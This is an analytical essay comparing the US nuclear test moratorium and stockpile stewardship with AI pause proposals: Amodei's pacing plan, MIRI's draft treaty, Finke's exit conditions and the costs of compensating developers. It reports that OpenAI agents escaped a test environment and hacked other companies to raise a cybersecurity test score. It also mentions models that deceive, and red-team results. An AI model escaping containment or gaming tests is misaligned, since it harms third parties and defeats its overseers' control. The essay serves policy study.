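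The law barred American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and Spring pointed out that India and Pakistan had lifted the bar by testing in 1998. Since then every president has been free to ask Congress for a test, but none has carried one out.

The most useful case is the George W. Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, declined to guarantee the moratorium and wanted to be able to resume testing at shorter notice. In 2007 Bush's secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said that a proposed new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, would improve the country's chances of continuing without tests. Congress refused to fund the warhead and Obama cancelled it, but the United States still did not test. Officials had overstated how much the moratorium depended on that programme, and they may have done the same with others.

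The United States also had a simpler reason not to resume full tests, regardless of how much Congress gave the laboratories. It has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more from a new round. After Trump's announcement, specialists agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could use the chance to catch up, according to Losey (2025), in *Experts*.

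Funding mattered more narrowly, because the laboratory directors could not honestly vouch for the weapons each year without people who understand warheads, and experiments to check their judgement. If a director had ever reported that an important warhead needed a test, a president would have found it very hard to refuse. Stewardship has so far prevented the need for such a report. Nobody knows how small a budget would have been enough, because Congress never tried a really small one. The testing halt survived the years of low funding before 2010, when the directors complained that their capabilities were eroding, which suggests it did not need budgets close to those of 2026.

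## What proposals for an AI pause offer developers and researchers

The US government could offer the weapons laboratories new work because it already funded them. But investors and customers pay for most of the work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, so a government that wanted an AI pause would have to deal with company boards, shareholders and researchers it does not employ.

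In 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers said they wanted to slow down but not stop. Researchers outside the companies have drafted international agreements that would go much further.

### What the companies said in September 2026

The statements followed a security breach that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) later reported that the pause covered only parts of OpenAI's frontier work.

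In late July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the four companies were asking Washington to help build a slowdown plan. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic had endorsed their petition and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this process would advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He also thought that agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12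 months.

Amodei proposed what he called pacing, not a pause. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic immediately committed to one part of the plan, letting independent evaluators work inside the company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that they would have much the same access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei wanted governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

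In the rest, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He wrote that some agreements would be legally difficult and would need government support, since antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. He also proposed that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

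*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three competitors replied within nine hours. The table combines that account with ABC News' report.

| Company | Announced | Conditions for slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators, starting at once | Limits on progress need other companies and government help; without China, companies can slow only as far as the US lead allows |
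| OpenAI | Outside evaluators; no stock-market listing in 2026 | None for starting safety work; Altman would welcome federal standards |
| SpaceXAI | Nothing specific | None given; Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | Demis Hassabis said the details still needed work |

Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But evaluators and a delayed listing do not restrict how fast anyone does research, and none of the four companies announced a numerical limit, such as a maximum training run size or a minimum time between models.

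David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know they were only trying to shape regulation in their favour or influence the coming election. He and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up.

The plan also needed help from President Donald Trump, who did not accept its premise. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying he did not mind guardrails provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, a condition close to the limit Amodei had set himself.

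### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025 four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposed treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

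The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

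The ban would have applied to many models already on the market. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Companies could have kept running these models but could not have trained them much further.

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips. An H100, a common AI chip in 2025, manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, so:

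time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 such chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

A limit on operations would not work for long if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to avoid it here.

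The draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and designing or making better AI chips. A technical body would sort this work into research scientists may continue under supervision and research they must stop. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the prohibited research.

Scientists could still apply AI to particular problems, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and climate modelling. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even from the limit of 10²⁴ operations. These permissions are the draft's nearest equivalent to the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed, but they would not cover the main work of a company that builds ever more capable general models.

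### How the limits would end

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits after years of successful research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the alignment methods work, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored international project to develop AI.

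Companies and researchers would care a great deal about when and how a pause ended, but early proposals concentrated on the restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how a pause could end. The paper assumed a limit on computing much like MIRI's, signed by China and the members of NATO. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specified how members would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Most set out only how a dissatisfied country could leave.

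Finke compared several conditions for raising the limit. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its arrival is not evidence that AI has become safer, and developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the final years preparing to race ahead. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that larger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one. A panel of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its judgement.

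Safety tests can also miss weaknesses. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

Finke recommended a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on them by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Developers and investors would at least have a date to plan around. Harold Brown's 1978 proposal would have given the weapons laboratories more certainty, because it included an announced return to testing.

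A country could also leave early, in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members that want to stay ahead must be free to train larger models by the time the data centre opens, so the notice period should be no longer than the shortest likely construction time. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The fastest current plan for one that uses a gigawatt of power is 12 months.

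Four months is fairly short for a treaty notice period, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The notice period would need to be shorter still if builders became faster. The calculation also assumes that members detect the construction on the day it starts and give notice at once. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

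MIRI's draft requires members to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. On Finke's assumptions, a country that built its data centre in four months would then have eight months before a departing member could legally respond. To stop non-members, Scher and colleagues rely on other means, including export controls on chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

A member that left the MIRI agreement would also have to hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. By contrast, the Joint Chiefs asked in 1963 that the United States stay ready to resume the nuclear tests it was giving up.

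The two proposals also differ from Amodei's in how much they depend on China. Finke estimates that American developers lead Chinese developers by about seven months. If that is right, Amodei's rule would let American companies slow down by a total of about seven months unless China slowed down too.

### What companies and investors would receive

Neither MIRI's draft nor Finke's recommendation promises money to companies, investors or researchers in return for accepting the limits. Two documents are too few to show how common such offers are, but these two describe in unusual detail what a pause would involve.

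MIRI's draft mostly offers companies permission to keep what they have. They would still own their chips and could sell access to existing models, subject to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

The commentary adds that the US government could take over private chips under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires it to pay for property it seizes for public use. An appendix suggests that owners could instead give up or move their chips voluntarily, with governments buying the chips or offering cheap electricity to owners who moved them. Governments might also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

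These government payments are the most explicit in the document, but Scher and colleagues give no sum. They expect the programme to be most useful for finding groups of about 100 chips or fewer, so it is not aimed at the frontier developers. The payments would cover hardware. The draft has no provision for the income a company would lose if it could not train its next model, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

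Some proposals would hurt companies less because development would continue. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would keep building more capable models, slowly and under a verified agreement. In return, they would have to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would keep a growing business but lose most of their trade secrets. Amodei's plan would be gentler, since he wants coordination to give developers time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage.

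The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given more attention to shareholders. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposed that one or more companies develop human-level AI within a framework set by governments. People around the world could buy shares, and investors would face less risk of a government seizing their holdings. But he proposed these protections as part of a plan to build advanced AI, not as compensation for halting its development.

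### What researchers would receive

MIRI's draft would directly affect a fairly small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

Under the draft, governments would keep in touch with these people and punish those who do prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview them and monitor where they work. The draft does not guarantee them a job, a salary or retraining.

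In their commentary, Scher and colleagues recognise that the agreement may put researchers out of work. They cite two precedents. Governments set up the International Science and Technology Center in 1994 to employ former Soviet nuclear scientists on peaceful projects, so that they would be less likely to help other countries build bombs. The United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, which the commentary gives as an example of controlling experts by "simply paying them well". But Scher and colleagues do not propose an obligation to support displaced researchers, a budget for that support or an organisation to employ them.

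They were more specific about people who report violations. Governments would have to protect these whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. The commentary considers paying them too, but warns that people might see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

A joint international laboratory could in principle employ some of the displaced researchers. Scher and colleagues discuss an international AI project, as does Finke, but both treat it as a condition for easing the limits, so it might not exist when people first lost their jobs. Finke thought such a project would let scientists give safety research a more suitable share of resources than competing companies do. Developers outside the project would remain under the original restrictions. Neither proposal explains who would get a place in the project or what it would pay.

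Scher and colleagues also want governments to fund research on safety and on testing AI systems. They expect the world to shift its efforts to alignment during the halt, which would create work for some researchers. They do not specify how much funding this research should receive or reserve any computing power for it. The exemption for safety evaluations would let researchers exceed the training limit, but they would still have to obtain the chips.

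### What governments would receive

The clearest incentives in MIRI's draft are for countries. Members could buy, make and run AI chips under supervision, while non-members would lose access to new chips and the equipment for making them. The United States and China would have the most power, because each could veto the technical body's decisions. They would also fund its regular budget, at least until they admitted other countries to the governing council.

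American officials have discussed a different benefit for the government, unconnected to any pause. They reportedly considered acquiring shares in major AI companies, and Altman floated the idea of OpenAI giving some up voluntarily, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A government with shares in a frontier developer would gain if the company grew and lose money if a pause lowered the company's value.

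## Whether a bargain like the laboratories' would work for an AI pause

No government has yet offered AI developers anything in return for stopping their work, so there is no result to examine. Unattributed conclusions in this section are inferences from the nuclear cases and the companies' finances. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes only on his own behalf, has written a useful essay on how companies and countries might hold back dangerous AI, and why they might fail.

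### Whose consent would matter

A treaty with China to pause AI would need the same two-thirds vote in the Senate that gave the laboratory directors their influence over test bans. Senators would again want expert advice. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that sell them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, just as many nuclear weapons experts worked at Los Alamos and Livermore.

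AI developers have less formal influence than the laboratories had, but more practical freedom. The laboratory directors write to the president each year to vouch for the country's deterrent, and AI company directors have no such role. Congress could also impose a pause by ordinary law, without a treaty. But Los Alamos could not have kept testing after losing the argument over a ban, because the government owned the bombs and the test site. An AI company, by contrast, can lobby, sue, or move its research to another country.

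Investors' power varies from company to company. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the board, and the seven founders will jointly control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. The law also requires the company to weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A few people could therefore accept a pause on Anthropic's behalf, even if the new shareholders objected.

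Those shareholders would still matter, because Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly spread over many years. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Sales will have to cover much of the difference, and investors who disliked a pause could refuse to lend or buy shares to cover the rest.

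Researchers can obstruct a pause by leaving and taking their knowledge elsewhere. Some have also left to protest the AI race. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry shortly before Amodei published his plan and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The closest counterparts of the Joint Chiefs are defence and intelligence officials. They would worry about China, as the Chiefs worried about the Soviet Union, and a president would find it hard to win a Senate vote against their advice. Carlsmith expects them to resist, in particular, a requirement that an international body approve each new model. The body's staff would need to see the developer's methods, and American officials would assume that China would soon have them too.

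A bargain like the one in 1963 would work best with these officials. They could ask for better intelligence on foreign data centres, a clear right to withdraw, and continued military use of existing models. A president could promise all of this because it concerns the government's own agencies, and it would cost little compared with what the companies spend. But the companies would get nothing from it, so their cooperation would have to come from law, their own fear of the technology, or a separate payment.

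### What compensation would cost

The $68.9 billion that Congress appropriated for weapons activities from 1996 to 2008 averages $5.3 billion a year. Frontier AI is a much larger business. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent more than $210 billion from July to September alone, so they now spend in about a month what Congress appropriated for weapons activities over those thirteen years.

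| Item | Amount | Multiple of $5.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons activities, yearly average, 1996–2008 | $5.3 billion | 1 |
| Weapons activities, 2026 regular budget | $20.4 billion | 4 |
| Anthropic's pay in shares, at the yearly rate of its third quarter | about $4.4 billion | 0.8 |
| Anthropic's computing, at the same yearly rate | about $39 billion | 7 |
| Anthropic's commitments due in the year from 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion | 13 |
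| Capital spending by the four large companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 136–140 |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The weapons account covers more than research, and adjusting for inflation would raise the older figures. The four companies' total includes spending unrelated to AI. Anthropic's computing bill covers serving customers as well as research, so the research portion must be smaller than the total.

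The figure for pay in shares is an estimate from Sacra's numbers. In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. Without the adjustments, it had an operating loss of about $0.6 billion. About $2 billion of the $3.1 billion difference went on matching donations. Most of the remaining $1.1 billion was probably shares for staff, including many who do no research.

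If only researchers receive compensation, a budget like that of stockpile stewardship could pay for a great deal of replacement research. Dividing $5.3 billion among the estimated 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies gives just over $1 million each per year. That might not match what they earn now, since pay in shares at just one company, Anthropic, comes close to $5.3 billion.

A pause may also cost researchers more in shares than in salary. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares at a company valuation of about $350 billion. By October, people expected the company to go public at a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Even if a government guaranteed a researcher's salary, she might still end up much poorer than she had expected.

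If the researchers also need computers, the cost rises quickly. If half of Anthropic's computing goes to research, replacing it would cost about $20 billion a year, roughly the regular American nuclear weapons budget for 2026, and would keep only one company's researchers busy. The half is a guess, but replacing a quarter would still cost about $10 billion a year.

**If investors receive compensation too,** the nuclear bargain is a poor comparison, because the sums could be far larger. A fall of one tenth in Anthropic's expected value would be $180 billion to $200 billion. All the weapons money from 1996 to 2008 would cover a fall of less than 4 per cent. Nobody knows how far the shares would fall. The drop might be modest, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, it would save the cost of training new ones, and its rivals could not overtake it. But investors are mostly paying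 for growth, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as recursive self-improvement, which a pause would be meant to stop.

Anthropic's suppliers would want their money as well. Tully counted $630 billion in computing contracts in the October filing and found that the company cannot cancel 70 per cent of them, so it must pay $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. A government should not add this sum to the fall in the share price, because a lower price would already reflect the burden of the contracts.

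Taxpayers funded stewardship, but they need not fund a research programme for AI. Anthropic alone held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A 1 per cent levy on the four large companies' capital spending would raise more than $7 billion a year at the 2026 rate, though a pause would probably reduce that spending.

Some losses would fall outside the industry, and no fund could compensate for them. If safe superintelligence would cure most diseases, people will die while they wait for it. Carlsmith takes a yearly death rate of 0.75 per cent, or about 60 million people, and assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI. He estimates that even if superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He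 thinks a yearly reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for the first few years, but perhaps not for decades. A test ban raised no comparable worry, since hardly anyone expected medical benefits from new warheads.

### Could replacement research stay apart from the banned work?

Stewardship had a fairly clear boundary, the self-sustaining chain reaction, which instruments could in principle detect. The laboratory directors also doubted that they could certify advanced new warheads without tests, which kept much of what the laboratories learned from being used in new weapons.

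AI has no such barrier between learning something and using it. A researcher can try a new method on a small model, soon see whether it helps, and send it to a colleague as a file. Some safety research has already had commercial uses. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

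How much this matters depends on the research. The judgements in this table are inferences, not the results of a study.

| Research | How it could raise capabilities | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against misuse, such as vaccines and computer security | Little direct effect | Ordinary safety rules |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Developers can train models on the tests, and ways of drawing out hidden abilities also make models more useful | Outside evaluators keep the tests secret |
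| Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside | Knowing how a model solves a problem may help someone build a better one | Review before publication |
| Training models to follow people's intentions | A more obedient model is a better product and a better research assistant | Work only on models that already exist |
| AI systems that do safety research | The same skills would help them design their successors | Close supervision, and perhaps a ban on the strongest systems |
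| Cheaper training | Developers can do more within a limit on operations | Leave it out of the programme |

The case for funding this work anyway is that a pause without it would achieve little. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made no sense, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers now need to study. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers have plenty to study. Carlsmith goes further and calls alignment research, including research by AI systems, the key goal of holding back AI development. He doubts that countries could keep up a strict halt for decades and expects the first few years to be the most valuable for this research.

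Carlsmith also sets out the opposing view. Someone who believes that researchers cannot align AI with anything like present methods, or who fears that they will accidentally make a breakthrough in capabilities, might want to stop most alignment research too. That person could give up on advanced AI altogether, or wait for technology that makes human researchers more capable. He points out that even those more capable researchers would eventually have to work on real AI systems, and would then face the same difficulty.

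His argument is persuasive for research on models that already exist. Hundreds of people could test them, study their internal workings and try to correct their behaviour without training anything larger. It is less persuasive for AI systems that do research themselves. Those systems could bring the fastest progress on safety, but a system that can run an alignment project can probably also run a project to improve its successor. A government might therefore find work for most displaced researchers and still have to forbid the project that the best of them most wanted to do.

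The funding could also distort judgements about when to end the pause. Finke warns that developers would try to meet the formal conditions for lifting a limit whether or not AI had become safer, and that other people might spend money to keep the limit after it had served its purpose. Researchers with generous safety budgets could easily become some of those people. The weapons laboratories similarly depended on stewardship, and their directors had to report each year on whether it was working. For AI, it would be wiser to keep grant holders off the panel that decides when training may resume.

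### Would readiness to resume make a pause safer?

American security officials would probably want an AI pause to include the kind of readiness the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1963, and with good reason. Carlsmith thinks a new political leader might take a country out of the agreement. The remaining countries could do little in response if they had dismantled their computers and dispersed their researchers. If they could restart promptly, a country would gain less by leaving, so fewer governments would be tempted to do so.

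Staying ready to resume would also cost much less for AI than it did for nuclear testing, which needed its own bases and aircraft. A country would not have to set up a readiness programme, because AI chips can serve customers during a pause and train models afterwards, and researchers who study existing models would keep many of their skills.

Unfortunately, this would also make it easy to leave suddenly. At the rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips performs 10²⁰ operations a second:

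10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations a second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

That is a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If inspectors took a week to notice the run and other countries took two more to restart their own training, the first country would have finished before the others began. A model of that size might not surpass the best ones from before the pause, but a larger data centre or a few more weeks of training could produce one that did.

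A few months' delay would matter more for AI than it did for nuclear testing. An AI developer can put a new model to work as soon as training ends, and that model can then help build the next one. Each side therefore has more reason to fear the other's readiness to resume.

Anthropic would also have a financial reason to want the pause over, because it would have to pay for most of its contracted computing capacity even if it could not use it for training. Unless governments stopped construction too, new data centres would keep opening, and companies would come out of the pause with far more computing capacity than they had at the start. Carlsmith calls this sort of build-up an overhang, and worries that progress might then arrive faster than people could adapt.

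Governments could try to keep researchers ready to resume work while limiting how quickly the hardware could be used. Finke describes proposals under which the members of an agreement would hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could stop a training run by withholding its key. Carlsmith mentions the cruder option of building approved data centres where other countries could attack them if the agreement collapsed. Both would reassure rivals more than a promise would, though the second could also start a war. Either way, the useful kind of readiness is visible to every member and takes longer to use than the others need to respond.

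### Would companies believe a yearly budget promise?

Congress has funded the weapons laboratories steadily, but AI companies would have good reasons to doubt that a similar promise of funding to them would hold. The armed services needed the laboratories' warheads, while few people defended readiness for atmospheric testing. Once a pause had begun, a programme to employ former AI developers might likewise have few defenders, especially among voters who thought the developers were already rich. Presidents also change their minds about AI, as Trump did in the autumn of 2026.

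A contract would be stronger than a letter from the president, because a company can sue over it. The US government signed contracts with electricity companies to begin collecting their spent nuclear fuel by 1998. It did not do so, the companies sued, and courts have since made it pay billions of dollars in damages. The companies still did not get the service, but money would be enough for an AI developer that wanted only to cover its costs.

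A trust fund helps if the government cannot withhold the money or take it back. The same electricity companies had paid fees into a federal fund for a permanent waste store, but Congress still controlled spending from it, and the country has no permanent store. An AI fund would need independent trustees and the full sum at the start, which would be $53 billion for ten years at $5.3 billion a year, ignoring interest. France's last nuclear tests were also secure compensation, because they could not be undone once they had taken place.

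But the payments should not be so secure that companies could take the money and resume training. Trustees could release it in yearly instalments to companies that passed inspection. It would also be dangerous to end the pause automatically whenever a payment was late, because Congress could then end it by cutting a budget. A safer contract would keep the limits in force and let the company claim damages. That would be stricter than the Senate's New START condition, which required only a report on any shortfall.

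The most valuable promise to investors might be a law setting out how a company can earn permission to train its next model, rather than a payment. Carlsmith describes a domestic system in which each developer would submit evidence of safety to a neutral regulator, keep its methods secret from competitors, and proceed if the regulator approved. He thinks a plan with a serious route to approval is more likely to win acceptance than one that only halts development. For a company whose value depends on future models, such a route would probably be worth more than a research grant. The system would be much harder to arrange between rival countries, since each would suspect the regulator's staff of leaking its secrets.

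### Objections to paying developers

Many people would find it offensive to pay companies to give up something dangerous that they had chosen to build. Paying them could also encourage others to start similar projects in the hope of a payment. Funding the weapons laboratories never raised these problems in quite the same way, because the laboratories had built bombs on the government's orders.

The objection is strong against compensating shareholders. Sacra notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about misaligned models and about the new restrictions that harmful behaviour could bring. Anyone who buys shares after reading this has accepted some of the risk. The objection is weaker against paying people to do useful safety research. Stewardship funded new work at the laboratories rather than compensating them for each cancelled test. If an industry levy covered the cost, the companies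 would in effect pay for their own researchers' new jobs.

A more practical objection is that the companies' leaders already want to slow down and fear their rivals more than they fear losing income. Berkowitz reported that the four biggest developers endorsed putting safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down alone.

Carlsmith uses an example to show why rivals' behaviour matters so much. Two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the other country does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If the other country is racing, you reduce the danger by racing too, but if it is holding back, racing raises the danger from 10 to 50 per cent. Each country therefore does best by copying the other. Game theorists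 call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

If companies see their situation this way, they need assurance that the others will stop too, and inspections would help more than payments. Payments would matter mainly for a developer that wanted to race even if everyone else stopped. Carlsmith says such actors may well exist, because some people do not believe the risks are real. A developer that expects to earn trillions from superintelligence and sees no danger in it would ask for more than any government could pay, so a pause would have to be enforced against it.

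The leaders' statements do not settle the matter, though, because they endorsed a slower pace rather than a halt. A pause would cost the leaders far more and might change their minds about how much income they were willing to lose.

The last objection is that researchers who get nothing from the bargain may carry on elsewhere. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This progress might slow if most researchers stopped, or speed up if AI systems took over the work. Either way, a few experienced people could make a secret project considerably more dangerous.

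That makes paying researchers the most promising part of the bargain. There are only a few thousand, and interesting work kept most of the nuclear test staff in place through the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. But a researcher who believed that superintelligence would save millions of lives might refuse a safety job at any salary, and an American programme would not reach those already working in other countries.

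Governments would still need to forbid the research. Carlsmith expects a determined government to deter most of it within its own borders, but thinks that ruling out secret research would take a frightening amount of surveillance. Offering several thousand people other work would reduce the risk of secret research more gently and leave fewer people to watch.
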